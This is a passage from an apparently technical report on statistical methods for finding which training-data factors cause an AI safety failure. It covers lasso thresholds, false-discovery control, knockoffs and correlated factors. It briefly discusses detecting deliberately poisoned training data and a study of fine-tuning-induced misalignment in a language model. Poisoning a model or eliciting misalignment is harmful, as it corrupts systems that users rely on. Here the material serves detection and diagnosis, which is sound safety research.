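Lin and colleagues also developed a version for large sources that contain smaller ones. In each run, they include each large source with one probability, then include each smaller source within the chosen large ones with another. They use one regression to find the large sources that matter, and a second, on the same models, to find which of the smaller sources inside those matter. They tested this on about 307,000 reviewers in 308 groups, with 15 poisoned reviewers in two of the groups. With 1,588 models, the method found 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost perfect precision, while a single regression on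 all the reviewers found none.

A safety team could use the same idea to find both the responsible dataset and the responsible part of it without a second round of training. The team would have to vary the parts within each dataset from the start, and finding the part takes more runs than finding the dataset. In this experiment, recall fell faster for individual reviewers than for groups as the number of models decreased.

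*Diagnosing AI Misbehavior* (Zhang, 2025) has since adapted the AME to graph neural networks, which learn from networks of linked items. It also deals with deliberate poisoning, where someone has planted a small set of causes.

### How many runs does the rate imply for 40 factors?

The rate describes how the number of models grows, but not how many a particular problem needs, because C is unknown. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the number of models was between 8 and 48 times k log₂ N. For three active factors among 40, k log₂ N is 3 × 5.3, or about 16, so the same multiples would mean about 130 to 770 runs. The team can do only 24, which is 1.5 times k log₂ N. About 11 runs are enough to meet the condition for the bound, but the bound may then allow errors larger than the effects themselves.

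This is a reason for caution, not a lower limit on the number of runs. If interactions are small, the 44-run Plackett-Burman design estimates all 40 main effects, so this problem shouldn't need 130 runs. The logarithmic rate saves the most runs when the list of candidates is very long. With 49,970 candidate photos, for example, 2,500 models is about a twentieth of the number of candidates.

The experiments should also need more runs than the worked example, for three reasons. Most of the candidates were single photos or individual users, which usually have weaker effects than a whole category of training data. Lin and colleagues explained one prediction at a time, which is noisier than a failure rate averaged over hundreds of responses. They also drew subsets at random, while a developer can choose a design with smaller correlations. However, all of their models were image classifiers or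 a small classifier of reviews, and some behaviours of language models vary so much between identical runs that the multiple could be higher.

### A threshold for finding exactly the right factors

A small total error doesn't guarantee that the lasso selects the right factors. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, asked how many runs it takes to identify all the active factors, with the correct signs, and no others. For N factors with k active, and a design whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, the answer is

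n = 2k × ln(N − k) + k + 1

As the problem grows, the probability of complete success approaches one if n exceeds this threshold by a fixed proportion. If n falls short by a fixed proportion, the probability approaches zero, whatever the penalty.

For three active factors among 40, the threshold is 6 × ln 37 + 4, or about 26 runs, so the team's 24 are slightly too few. The number of active factors matters much more than the length of the list:

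| Active factors | Candidates | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 18 runs |
| 3 | 40 | 26 runs |
| 4 | 40 | 34 runs |
| 5 | 40 | 42 runs |
| 3 | 400 | 40 runs |

If there were five active factors instead of three, the team would do better with the 44-run Plackett-Burman design.

The threshold is only a rough guide for such a small problem, because the theorem applies as the numbers of active factors, inactive factors and runs all grow without limit. In Wainwright's simulations with 128, 256 and 512 factors, the probability of success rose around the predicted point, and more abruptly for larger problems. With 40 factors the change should be gradual, so 24 runs are not much worse than 26. A design of on/off factors with deliberately small correlations may also do better than one with random entries.

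Complete success is a demanding standard too. The more generous rule of one active factor for every three runs came from simulations that measured how many of the active factors a method found. A team that can test suspected factors in further runs may accept a list that includes the main causes and a few harmless factors.

### Enough signal over noise

The formula for the threshold doesn't contain the noise, but Wainwright's theorem has separate conditions for it. The penalty λ must be much larger than

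σ × √(ln(N − k)/n)

so that it removes the harmless factors, and the smallest true coefficient must be much larger than λ. In the worked example, the expression equals 4 × √(ln 37/24), or about 1.6, while the coefficient of C is 3. No penalty can be much larger than 1.6 and also much smaller than 3.

Suppose all 40 columns were uncorrelated, so that soft thresholding applied exactly, and each estimated effect had a standard error of 1.6 points. The best threshold would be about 4.75 points. If the noise were normal, C's estimated effect would fall below this threshold about 22% of the time, and at least one harmless factor's estimate would exceed it about 13% of the time. The lasso would select exactly A, B and C in about two thirds of experiments. The columns of a real 24-run design are correlated, so the team should expect a lower success rate.

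### Weakly correlated columns

Correlations between factors can make the lasso select a harmless factor even without noise. Suppose a harmless factor has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the active factors A, B and C, which are uncorrelated with one another. The lasso shrinks its estimates of the active factors' effects, which leaves part of each effect unexplained. The harmless factor is correlated with all three unexplained parts, and these contributions add up to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times the penalty. The lasso selects the harmless factor because this total exceeds the penalty.

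Wainwright's general condition is similar. For every harmless factor, if one predicts its column from the columns of the active factors, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to less than 1. The team doesn't know in advance which factors are active, but a computer can quickly check the condition for all 9,880 possible sets of three in the planned design.

Lin and colleagues' method doesn't remove this problem. Its columns are uncorrelated on average over all possible subsets, but in any 24 runs some will be strongly correlated by chance. When two factors are almost always present together, the lasso selects between them almost arbitrarily.

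### Sparsity

If many factors each contribute a little, there is no short list of causes for the lasso to find. Suppose 30 of the 40 factors added 0.8 points each, which would also explain the rise from 4% to 28%. Each effect would be only half its standard error, and any factors that passed the threshold would do so mostly by luck. Lin and colleagues extend their bound to cases with a few large effects and many tiny ones, but the tiny effects limit the accuracy it can guarantee, however many models one trains.

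Signs of this also appeared in practice. In a test on 39 ordinary CIFAR-10 test photos instead of poisoned ones, the lasso failed to reach a solution within an hour for four of them, possibly because no sparse explanation existed. For the others, removing the training photos it selected lowered the network's confidence but often left its answer unchanged, because the rest of the class still supported the prediction.

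A safety failure could resemble either situation. A mislabelled dataset is similar to deliberate poisoning, while a general tendency to comply with harmful requests may come from small effects of many factors. The team can check roughly which applies by training one run with all factors off, though that single run will be noisy. If the failure rate falls by 24 points but the selected factors account for only 10, the rest of the effect is probably spread over factors that the lasso missed.

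### Additivity

The equation at the start of this section assumes that each factor adds the same amount whatever else is present. Small departures from this assumption act mostly as noise. If A and B had an interaction of 6 points, leaving it out of the equation would add 9 to the existing variance of 16, raising the standard deviation from 4 points to 5. But in a design with few runs, part of this extra variation can look like the effect of a harmless factor.

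Redundant causes are a greater problem, because any one of them may be enough to produce the failure. Suppose ten sources can each cause it alone. If each run includes each source with probability p = 0.5, all ten are absent in only one run in 1,024, so almost every run fails and no source appears to matter. With p = 0.2, all ten are absent in about 11% of runs. Lin and colleagues therefore vary p. When they fixed it at 0.5 in the handwritten-digit task, recall dropped from 79% to 8% with the same number of models. No single value of p worked well for every task, or even for every prediction within one task.

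When effects add together, varying p makes the estimates less precise. The standard error of an AME is √v × σ/√M, if the analysis accounts for the other active factors. With p = 0.5, v is 4 and the standard error is 1.6 points for 24 runs. With the four values from 0.2 to 0.8, it is 1.9 points, so the team would need 30% more runs for the same precision. With only three causes, varying p is probably not worth the extra runs, since all three are absent in one run out of eight even at p = 0.5. A team that suspects many redundant causes should include each factor in fewer than half of the runs.

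### Choosing the penalty

The result of the lasso depends on λ. The bound of Lin and colleagues guarantees that a suitable λ exists, but calculating it would require quantities they didn't know, so they used cross-validation. They fitted the lasso to some of the runs, predicted the rest, and repeated this with different runs left out. They divided their models into 20 groups and took the largest λ whose prediction error was within one standard deviation of the lowest. For ordinary photos this rule selected few images or none, so they switched to the λ with the lowest error. Ilyas and colleagues also chose λ by how well it predicted held-out models. Both teams had hundreds or thousands of models for this.

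With 24 runs, cross-validation is much less dependable. If the team divides them into five groups, each fit uses only 19 or 20 runs, and a single unusual run can change which λ looks best. In Weese and colleagues' simulations of supersaturated experiments, the lasso with five groups missed more active factors than any other method. The version that left out one run at a time found the most active factors, but it also selected the largest number of harmless ones. Cross-validation is used to choose the λ that gives the best predictions. A harmless factor with a small coefficient barely worsens predictions, while a large penalty worsens them a lot by shrinking the real effects.

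Cross-validation is only part of the problem. Weese and colleagues also tested best-subsets regression, which looks for the best-fitting equation with one factor, with two factors and so on, without shrinking the coefficients. When they chose the number of factors by cross-validation, leaving out one run at a time, it was one of the two best methods for designs with more factors than runs.

The other was the Gauss-Lasso, which doesn't use cross-validation. For each λ, it discards coefficients smaller than a tenth of the largest one, refits the remaining factors with ordinary regression, and calculates

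BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + q × ln(n)

where RSS is the sum of squared differences that remain and q is the number of coefficients in the refitted equation. It then chooses the λ with the lowest BIC, so an extra factor has to improve the fit enough to justify its place. In all four simulated scenarios, however, every effect was larger relative to the noise than that of factor A, so even these two methods could do worse on a safety failure.

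A team that has measured the noise σ from repeated runs can also use it to set the penalty λ. In the ideal case above, the largest estimate among the 37 harmless factors is typically about 4 points from zero, so a threshold slightly above 4 points is a sensible start. The team can then lower λ gradually and note the order in which factors enter the equation. A factor that enters early and stays in over a wide range of λ is a better suspect than one that appears only at the value selected by cross-validation.

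## How can the number of wrongly blamed factors be controlled?

The lasso gives the team a list of suspected factors but doesn't estimate how many of them are harmless. Testing each factor separately doesn't solve this. In the worked example, 37 of the 40 factors have no effect. If the team blames every factor with a p-value below 0.05, it will blame 37 × 0.05, or nearly two, harmless factors on average. If the tests are independent, it has only a 15% chance of blaming none (0.95³⁷). Even if it also finds A, B and C, about a third of its list will typically be harmless, and it will rewrite good data unnecessarily.

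Statisticians measure this kind of error in two main ways. The family-wise error rate is the probability of blaming at least one harmless factor. The false discovery rate is the expected share of harmless factors among those blamed. If R is the number of factors blamed and V the number of those that are harmless, it is

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

so an experiment that blames nothing counts as having no error. If no factor is active, the two rates are equal, because any factor the team blames is then a mistake. The false discovery rate is the more lenient standard when there are many causes, since two mistakes in a list of 40 may be acceptable. With three causes it allows little more, because one mistake in a list of four is already 25%.

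The simplest way to limit the family-wise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. For a 5% rate and 40 factors, the team blames a factor only if its p-value is below 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This works for any dependence between the tests, because the probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of each test's error probability.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

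The best-known way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank r with

α × r/m

where α is the permitted false discovery rate. It finds the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below this threshold and blames every factor up to that rank. For 40 factors and a rate of 10%, the thresholds rise in steps of 0.0025. Suppose the five smallest p-values are those below and the other 35 are all above 0.1. (The numbers are invented.)

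| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0061 | 0.0050 | No |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 0.0075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0100 | No |
| 5 | 0.0340 | 0.0125 | No |

The largest rank that passes is 3, so the team blames the top three factors, even though the one at rank 2 missed its own threshold. It blames all three because a cut-off of 0.0075 for all 40 factors would let through at most 40 × 0.0075 = 0.3 harmless factors on average, which is 10% of a list of three. The team would have blamed all five factors if it had tested each at the 5% level, and only the first if it had used the Bonferroni correction.

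The guarantee requires valid p-values that are either independent or dependent in certain favourable ways. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) points out that p-values from an ordinary regression don't generally meet this condition. According to the paper, the false discovery rate usually stays below its target in practice, but the share of mistakes can vary a lot between experiments. The team might blame nothing in most experiments, but be wrong far more than 10% of the time when it does blame something. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (Luo, Fithian and Lei, 2022) describes an adjusted version of the procedure that has a proven guarantee in linear regression and almost the same power.

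The stricter thresholds also increase the number of runs. A two-sided p-value of 0.0025 corresponds to an estimate 3.02 standard errors from zero, so 80% power requires a true effect of 3.02 + 0.84 = 3.86 standard errors. For factor C, which adds 6 points, the number of runs is therefore

n = (3.86 × 2 × 4/6)² ≈ 27

compared with 14 if C were the only factor tested. This assumes that the columns are uncorrelated and that the team knows the standard deviation between identical runs. With 24 runs under the same assumptions, C would pass the first threshold 74% of the time. It would pass the third threshold, which applies if A and B have smaller p-values, 84% of the time.

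No 24-run design has uncorrelated columns for 40 factors, and an ordinary regression with more factors than runs doesn't give p-values. The 44-run Plackett-Burman design has uncorrelated columns, and C would pass the first threshold in about 97% of experiments. But fitting 40 effects and an average leaves only three spare results for estimating the noise. If the team relied on those three, an estimated effect would typically have to exceed 11 points to pass, instead of 3.6 with a known standard deviation, so even factor A would usually fail. A team that plans to use this procedure should use some runs for repeats.

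### Randomisation tests

When the team decides at random which runs include a factor, it can calculate a p-value without assuming anything about the noise. In the one-factor example, the failure rates were 2, 5, 6 and 11% in the four runs without the factor and 8, 9, 14 and 17% in the four runs with it. Suppose the team had chosen the four runs with the factor at random. If the factor has no effect on any run, each run would have had the same failure rate either way, so the team can work out what the difference between the averages would have been for every other choice of four runs.

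There are 70 ways to choose four runs from eight. In 8 of them, the averages differ by at least the observed 6 points in either direction, so the p-value is 8/70, or 0.11. The t-test gave 0.08, but it assumes normally distributed noise. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) credits this randomization test to the statistician Ronald Fisher.

The number of possible assignments limits how small the p-value can be. Of the 70 ways to split eight runs evenly, only one puts the four highest failure rates in the group with the factor, and only one puts the four lowest there. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029, which is above the first Benjamini-Hochberg threshold however large the effect. Meeting that threshold with an even split takes at least 12 runs, which have 924 possible assignments and a minimum p-value of about 0.002.

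The calculation has to match how the team assigned the factor. *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies* (2017) notes that the p-value depends on which assignments were possible and how likely each one was. If the team had tossed a coin for each run instead of fixing the split at four and four, the calculation would have to include uneven splits too.

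The test is also limited to the hypothesis that the factor has no effect on any run. *Randomized Experiments with Ambiguous Record Linkage* (2026) points out this limitation in a more complicated setting. If a factor raises the failure rate in some runs and lowers it equally in others, its main effect is zero, but the hypothesis is still false. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the factor affects at least some runs, but not necessarily that it changes the failure rate on average.

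### Testing one factor among many

Candès and colleagues extend this idea to experiments with many factors in what they call the conditional randomisation test. Suppose the team tossed a coin for every factor in every run. To test factor A, it:

1. calculates a measure of A's importance, such as the absolute value of its lasso coefficient
2. replaces A's column with new coin tosses, leaving the other 39 columns and the failure rates unchanged, and calculates the measure again
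3. repeats the second step K times

The p-value is

(1 + number of replacements with at least as large a measure) / (K + 1)

If A has no effect given the other factors, its real column is just another set of coin tosses, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 columns. The p-value is valid for any number of runs and any relationship between the factors and the failure rate. The choice of measure affects only the test's power.

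*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) applied the conditional randomisation test to surveys that randomly vary the attributes of fictional people. In one survey, 1,583 Americans chose between political candidates with 13 random attributes. The original analysis compared averages and found no clear effect of gender in congressional elections. The conditional randomisation test used a measure that included interactions, and it detected an effect. The same kind of measure could reveal a data factor that is harmful only in combination with another, but 24 runs contain far less information about interactions than thousands of survey answers.

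Computation hardly limits the test with 40 factors and 24 runs, although Candès and colleagues describe it as a major limitation in general because the test needs many regressions per factor. The team needs at least 399 replacements per factor to reach a p-value of 0.0025, but each one only requires refitting a small regression, not training another model.

Low power is the greater problem. If the measure is the difference between averages, the effects of A, B and C all add to the noise, and an estimate has to be about 10 points to reach the 0.0025 threshold. Factor A would reach that size in about half of experiments, B in a quarter and C in a tenth. A measure based on the lasso can do better because it accounts for the other active factors, but it can't be expected to exceed the 74% power calculated for C in an ideal design.

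The test also conflicts with the advice to choose a design with small correlations. Suppose the team uses half of a 48-run Plackett-Burman design, which has 46 columns, and assigns its 40 factors to columns at random. Once the columns of the other 39 factors are fixed, only seven columns are possible for A, so its p-value can never be below 1/7. Setting each factor by coin toss in each run leaves about 17 million possible columns for A, but chance correlations are larger. A compromise is to draw many random tables and use one with small correlations, but then any replacement column for A must also give a table that passes the same correlation check.

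### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without p-values. Barber and Candès introduced them in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) for experiments with at least as many observations as variables. Candès and colleagues later developed a version that also works when there are fewer observations than variables.

The team first makes an artificial copy of each factor, called its knockoff. If it chose the factors for each run by coin toss, it makes the copy by tossing again for every run with the same odds. The copies appear only in the regression table, not in training, so they can't affect the failure rate. Adding them brings the table to 80 columns.

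The team then fits the lasso to all 80 columns and calculates a comparison statistic for each factor j:

Wⱼ = |coefficient of the factor| − |coefficient of its copy|

An active factor should have a large positive W. For a harmless factor, the real column and the copy are both coin tosses that don't affect the failure rate, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of factors with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many harmless factors have W at or above t.

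Finally, the team chooses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of factors with W ≤ −t) / (number of factors with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the permitted false discovery rate. It blames every factor with W at or above t. Candès and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q for any number of runs.

The proof doesn't require effects to add together, but it does require the exact probability distribution of the factors. In most applications, such as genetics, researchers have to estimate this distribution. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that errors in the estimate can raise the false discovery rate in proportion to their size. A team that randomized the factors itself avoids these errors because it knows the distribution exactly. Knockoffs also work when the probability of including each factor varies from run to run, as it does when Lin and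 colleagues estimate the average marginal effect. They drew each knockoff copy with the same probability as the original and added columns to the regression that record which probability each run used.

The coin-toss argument doesn't apply to a fixed table such as a Plackett-Burman design. The original version of knockoffs does apply, but its exact guarantee needs at least twice as many runs as factors, which is 80 runs in the worked example. It can also perform very badly in some designs. *Whiteout* (2021) gives conditions under which even the best possible fixed-design knockoffs find fewer effects than the Bonferroni correction. According to Luo and colleagues, a typical case is an experiment that compares many treatments with a single control group. A team runs this kind of experiment when it removes one factor at a time and compares every result with the full recipe.

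### Why three causes are too few

Suppose the lasso gives these five factors a nonzero W and all the others a W of zero:

| Factor | Truly active? | W |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2.9 |
| B | Yes | 2.1 |
| C | Yes | 1.1 |
| D | No | −0.6 |
| E | No | 0.4 |

This result is nearly ideal, since the three causes have the three largest values. At a threshold of 1.1, no factor has a W of −1.1 or below, so the ratio is (1 + 0)/3, or 33%. At 0.4, the ratio is (1 + 1)/4, or 50%. No threshold brings the ratio down to 10%, so the team can't blame any factor.

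Because of the 1 in the numerator, the ratio can't fall to 10% unless at least ten factors are above the threshold, even if no W is negative. *Asymptotically Optimal Knockoff Statistics via the Masked Likelihood Ratio* (2022) restates the rule as sorting the factors by the absolute size of W and finding the largest k for which at least (k + 1)/(1 + q) of the top k are positive. For k = 10 and q = 0.1, that is 11/1.1 = 10, so all ten must be positive. For any smaller k, the required number exceeds k.

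If a failure has three causes, a team can therefore never report just those three at a 10% rate, however strong their effects are or however many models it trains. It could report a list of ten only if at least seven harmless factors also happened to have large positive values, which has a probability of about 1 in 128. Permitting a rate of one third would allow a list of three, but one of them could easily be harmless.

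Candès and colleagues also give a version without the added 1, which would blame A, B and C in the table. Lin and colleagues chose this version because it works better with few causes. It controls a different quantity, however:

E[V / (R + 1/q)] ≤ q

With q = 0.1, the denominator is the number of blamed factors plus ten. If one of three blamed factors is harmless, the actual share of mistakes is 1/3, but the formula gives 1/13, or about 8%. Someone who blamed only one factor in every experiment, always a harmless one, would score 1/11 and still satisfy the guarantee.

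The difference is large in the worked example. Suppose A, B and C have the largest values of W and every harmless factor has a nonzero W. With fewer than ten factors on the list, the relaxed rule selects every factor whose W is greater than the magnitude of the most negative W. Each harmless factor's W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the list will include about one harmless factor on average, and the actual false discovery rate will be nearly 20%. If none of the 40 factors were active, then in about half of experiments the team would still blame at least one. The lasso can lower both figures because it sets many coefficients to zero, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

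Lin and colleagues obtained high precision with the relaxed rule, which is good evidence that it works for their tasks, but they trained hundreds or thousands of models for each task.

Luo and colleagues improve on ordinary knockoffs while keeping the exact guarantee. When ordinary knockoffs select no factors, they make no errors, so most of the permitted error rate goes unused. Calibrated knockoffs use the remainder to test each unselected factor again, so they select every factor the ordinary method does and sometimes more. In a simulation of 200 clinical trials with five drugs each, ten of the 1,000 drugs worked. Ordinary knockoffs found more of these ten than Benjamini-Hochberg at a permitted error rate of 20% but failed at stricter rates, while calibrated knockoffs outperformed both methods.

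The fixed-design version of this repair still needs twice as many runs as factors, so 24 runs could test at most 12 factors. Luo and colleagues also describe a version for randomly assigned factors, which could in principle handle 40 factors. *Controlling the false discovery rate in high-dimensional linear models using model-X knockoffs* (2025) combines knockoffs with p-values, but its simulations use 200 and 500 observations.

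### Stability selection

A harmless factor that fits the results by luck may lose its apparent effect when the team leaves out some of the runs. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) presents a method based on this. The team applies the lasso to a random half of its runs and records which factors the lasso selects. After about 100 such draws, the team keeps the factors selected in at least a share π of the draws, for example 90%.

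If the lasso selects s of the p factors in a typical half, the expected number of harmless factors on the final list is at most

s² / ((2π − 1) × p)

For 40 factors and π = 0.9, the bound is s²/32. If the lasso selects five factors each time, the expected number of mistakes is at most 25/32, or about 0.8. To report three factors, the lasso must select each of them in at least 90% of the halves, so s must be at least 2.7 and the bound at least 0.23. A bound that low would be a useful guarantee for a list of three, and the team wouldn't need to know the noise level to obtain it.

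The bound assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that all harmless factors are equally likely to be selected. The second condition holds if independent coin tosses, with the same probability for every factor, decide which factors each training run includes. Otherwise it can fail, for instance when one harmless factor often occurs together with an active one.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. They left six genes unchanged and shuffled the values of the rest, so that the shuffled genes couldn't be related to the outcome. The lasso with cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes were all unshuffled. When they also randomly varied the penalty on each gene, all six unshuffled genes came before any shuffled gene.

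Splitting the runs in half is a disadvantage in a small experiment, because 24 runs leave only 12 in each half. By Wainwright's threshold, the lasso needs about 26 runs to identify exactly the three active factors among 40, so it will often miss A, B or C in a half. The final list may then include few wrongly blamed factors only because it includes few factors at all.

*Variable selection with error control* (2011) modifies the method to use both halves of every split and to count factors that the lasso would rarely select, instead of harmless factors. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that these changes remove the two assumptions above, and that further assumptions about the distribution of selection frequencies make the bound tighter. But the new count is less useful for attribution, since a harmless factor that the lasso often selects because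 it is correlated with a real cause doesn't count as an error.

### The order in which factors enter the lasso

Ranking factors by the order in which they enter the lasso as its penalty is gradually lowered is sensible, but it doesn't control how many are wrongly blamed. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) describes a simulation with 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent variables, 200 of which had strong effects. On average, the lasso had found only 32 of those 200 when the first variable with no effect entered. By the time it had found all 200, about 15% of the variables it had selected had no effect. Ordinary regression, which was possible because there were more observations than variables, ranked all 200 above the rest almost every time.

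Su and colleagues attribute this result to the part of each effect that shrinkage leaves unexplained. Neither weak effects nor strong correlations can explain it. With many active variables, the unexplained parts act like noise, and some harmless variable will fit them by chance. Su and colleagues prove that the problem persists even without real noise.

The theorem applies when the share of active variables stays constant as the problem grows, so it doesn't contradict Wainwright's result, which allows perfect selection when causes are rare enough. With three active factors there are only three remainders, so the effect should be weaker than with 200. But the team can't assume the first three factors to enter are the causes, especially since its design has larger correlations and much noisier results.

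### P-values after selection

If the team refits an ordinary regression to the factors the lasso selected, the p-values will usually be too small, because the regression tests those factors as if the team had chosen them in advance. The refitted effects can be too large for the same reason.

Suppose none of the 40 factors had any effect and the team tested only the one with the largest estimate. In an ideal design with independent estimates, that factor's p-value would be below 0.05 in 87% of experiments and typically about 0.017. The regression output would not show that the team had chosen this factor from 40.

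Methods for inference after selection correct for using the same results to select factors and to test them. They calculate how likely a result is among only those experiments in which the lasso would have made the same selection. Candès and colleagues note that these methods adjust p-values after another procedure has chosen the factors, whereas their own method, knockoffs, chooses the factors. They add that the methods rely on assumptions such as normally distributed noise, and test a factor's coefficient in the selected equation rather than in one with all the factors. If the lasso missed factor A and selected a harmless factor correlated with it, the harmless factor can have a real coefficient in the selected equation, because it partly stands in for A. Testing the selected factors on new runs avoids reusing the results, so the luck that led to the selection doesn't carry over.

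P-values for yes-or-no outcomes can be wrong even without selection. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regression, the standard method for such outcomes, with 500 observations and 200 variables. Harmless variables had p-values below 0.05 about 17% of the time instead of 5%. This is another reason to analyse each run's failure rate rather than only whether the model passed.

### Which method suits which experiment?

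| Experiment | Expected causes | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more runs, one factor chosen in advance | One | Randomisation test |
| 24 runs, 40 factors assigned by coin toss | A few strong ones | Conditional randomisation test with Bonferroni correction |
| 44 balanced runs, plus repeats to measure noise | Any number | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| About 100 runs or more, factors assigned by coin toss | A few | Stability selection |
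| Hundreds of runs, factors assigned by coin toss | Ten or more | Knockoffs |

The numbers of runs in the last two rows are rough estimates based on the sizes of published experiments. For the 24-run experiment, a Bonferroni correction at a 10% rate uses a threshold of 0.0025 for every factor, which is also the threshold in the first step of Benjamini-Hochberg. The Bonferroni correction is valid however the p-values are related.

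A team that uses this threshold will probably miss factor C and may miss B. If it can do a few more runs to check the suspected factors, it is better off accepting a longer list at this stage, because it can rule out harmless factors later but won't test a cause it has already dropped.

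## What happens when factors occur together or act together?

Regression and the error-control methods built on it work best when factors vary independently and their effects are additive. Correlation can violate the first condition and interaction the second. Correlated factors tend to occur together, so few runs contain one without the other. The team can reduce correlation by training different runs. Factors interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Interaction comes from how the model learns, so it would remain even in a perfectly balanced experiment.

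### What correlation costs

Suppose a developer tries to save money by using the records of 40 earlier models instead of training new ones. Two factors, P and Q, were both present in 19 of these runs and both absent in another 19. One run had only P, and one had only Q. If present is coded as +1 and absent as −1, P and Q have a correlation of ρ = 0.9.

To separate P's effect from Q's, a regression can use only the part of P's column that Q's column doesn't predict. The best prediction of x_P from x_Q is ρx_Q, which leaves x_P − ρx_Q. The variance of this remainder is

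1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²

so n runs provide only as much information about P as n(1 − ρ²) runs with uncorrelated factors. The standard error of the main effect becomes

2σ/√(n(1 − ρ²))

and the number of runs needed for a given precision grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), the variance inflation factor. The last column of the table applies it to a 6-point effect with a standard deviation of 4 points between identical runs.

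| Correlation | Variance inflation | Runs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 73 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 700 |

Moderate correlations therefore do little harm, and only very strong ones are a severe problem. With more than two factors, ρ² becomes the share of the variance in P's column that the other columns together predict.

In the 40 old runs, the estimated effects of P and Q each have a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 1.3 if the factors were uncorrelated. The sum of the two effects has a standard error of only 1.3 points, because 38 of the runs have either both factors or neither. The difference between the effects has a standard error of 5.7 points, because it depends entirely on the one run with only P and the one run with only Q. The records can therefore show that the pair is harmful, but they provide little evidence about which factor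 is responsible.

### Old recipes and designed experiments

Factors are often strongly correlated in old recipes, because developers add several datasets in the same release or get several kinds of examples from one supplier. In a designed experiment, the team can usually remove this correlation by editing the data. It can train one version with P and matched replacements for Q, and another with Q and matched replacements for P. Old recipes may also differ in ways nobody recorded, and no regression on the records can correct for those differences.

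A correlation is harder to break when both properties belong to the same examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, met this problem while studying whether emergent misalignment is reversible. They had 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky and a safe answer, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. The first stage produced broad misalignment. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove most of it, and the model stayed aligned even when it was trained on the risky answers again.

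The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made each safe answer about as long as its risky counterpart, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the risky answers could misalign the model again. The original dataset matched the questions, but "safe" and "long" always occurred together, so no number of runs on it could have separated their effects.

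This experiment used one base model, and Rao and colleagues report no repeated seeds, so some of the change could be run-to-run variation. Shortening an answer also removes some of its content. The result is good evidence that the first conclusion was unreliable, but weaker evidence that length itself was the cause.

### When the lasso selects a harmless factor

Ordinary regression needs only a third more runs when two factors have a correlation of 0.5. The same correlation can make the lasso fail, because a harmless factor that is correlated with several real causes can pick up the parts of their effects that shrinkage leaves unexplained.

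Suppose A and B are the only active factors, their columns are uncorrelated, and a harmless factor has a correlation of ρ with each. The two unexplained parts then contribute 2ρ times the penalty, so the lasso keeps the harmless factor out only if

2ρ < 1, or ρ < 0.5

This inequality doesn't depend on the number of runs or the size of the penalty, so when ρ is 0.5 or higher, training more models or changing the penalty won't make the lasso reliably select only A and B.

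This is a special case of Wainwright's condition for correlated columns, known as the irrepresentable condition. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) proved that, for a fixed list of factors, the condition is almost exactly what the lasso needs to find the right set as the data grow. If it fails, the lasso isn't reliable even when the analyst can choose the best penalty for each dataset with hindsight.

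A set of old recipes could violate the condition. Suppose A and B were each present in a quarter of the runs, independently of each other, and a harmless formatting style appeared in every run with A or B and in no others. The style then has a correlation of about 0.65 with each of them. Its correlation with the failure rate reflects 0.65 × (10 + 8), or nearly 12 points, while A's reflects only 10. The lasso would select the formatting style before either real cause.

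Zhao and Yu simulated a similar case with 1,000 observations and a harmless variable that had a correlation of 2/3 with each of two active ones. The lasso selected the harmless variable first and never dropped it. When they reversed the sign of one active variable's effect, the two unexplained parts cancelled and the lasso selected the right variables. A safety team can't expect this cancellation, because most of its suspected factors should push the failure rate in the same direction.

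The condition is more likely to hold when few factors are active. With one active factor, it always holds unless another factor is a perfect copy. With q active factors, it holds if every correlation in the design is below 1/(2q − 1), which is 0.2 for three. A random design with 40 factors in 24 runs doesn't meet this limit, since its largest correlation is usually around 0.67. The lasso may still succeed, because the limit covers the worst arrangement of active factors. Zhao and Yu also generated random correlation patterns for 32 variables. The condition held in 83% of them with four active variables, but in only 22% with eight.

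If the condition fails but weaker conditions hold, the lasso still selects the active variables, along with a limited number of harmless ones, according to *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008). The team can therefore use the lasso to make a shortlist, then compare equations fitted to different subsets of it without shrinking the coefficients. Zhao and Yu found that this two-step approach selected the right variables in their simulations. It needs enough runs to tell the subsets apart, so the run requirement in the table above still applies.

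### Can correlated factors be ranked at all?

A team may want to rank its suspects even if it can't be certain about any of them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that when features are correlated, no ranking can have all the properties people want. Their subject is the input features of a trained model, such as income and debt in a credit model, and they define the properties as follows:

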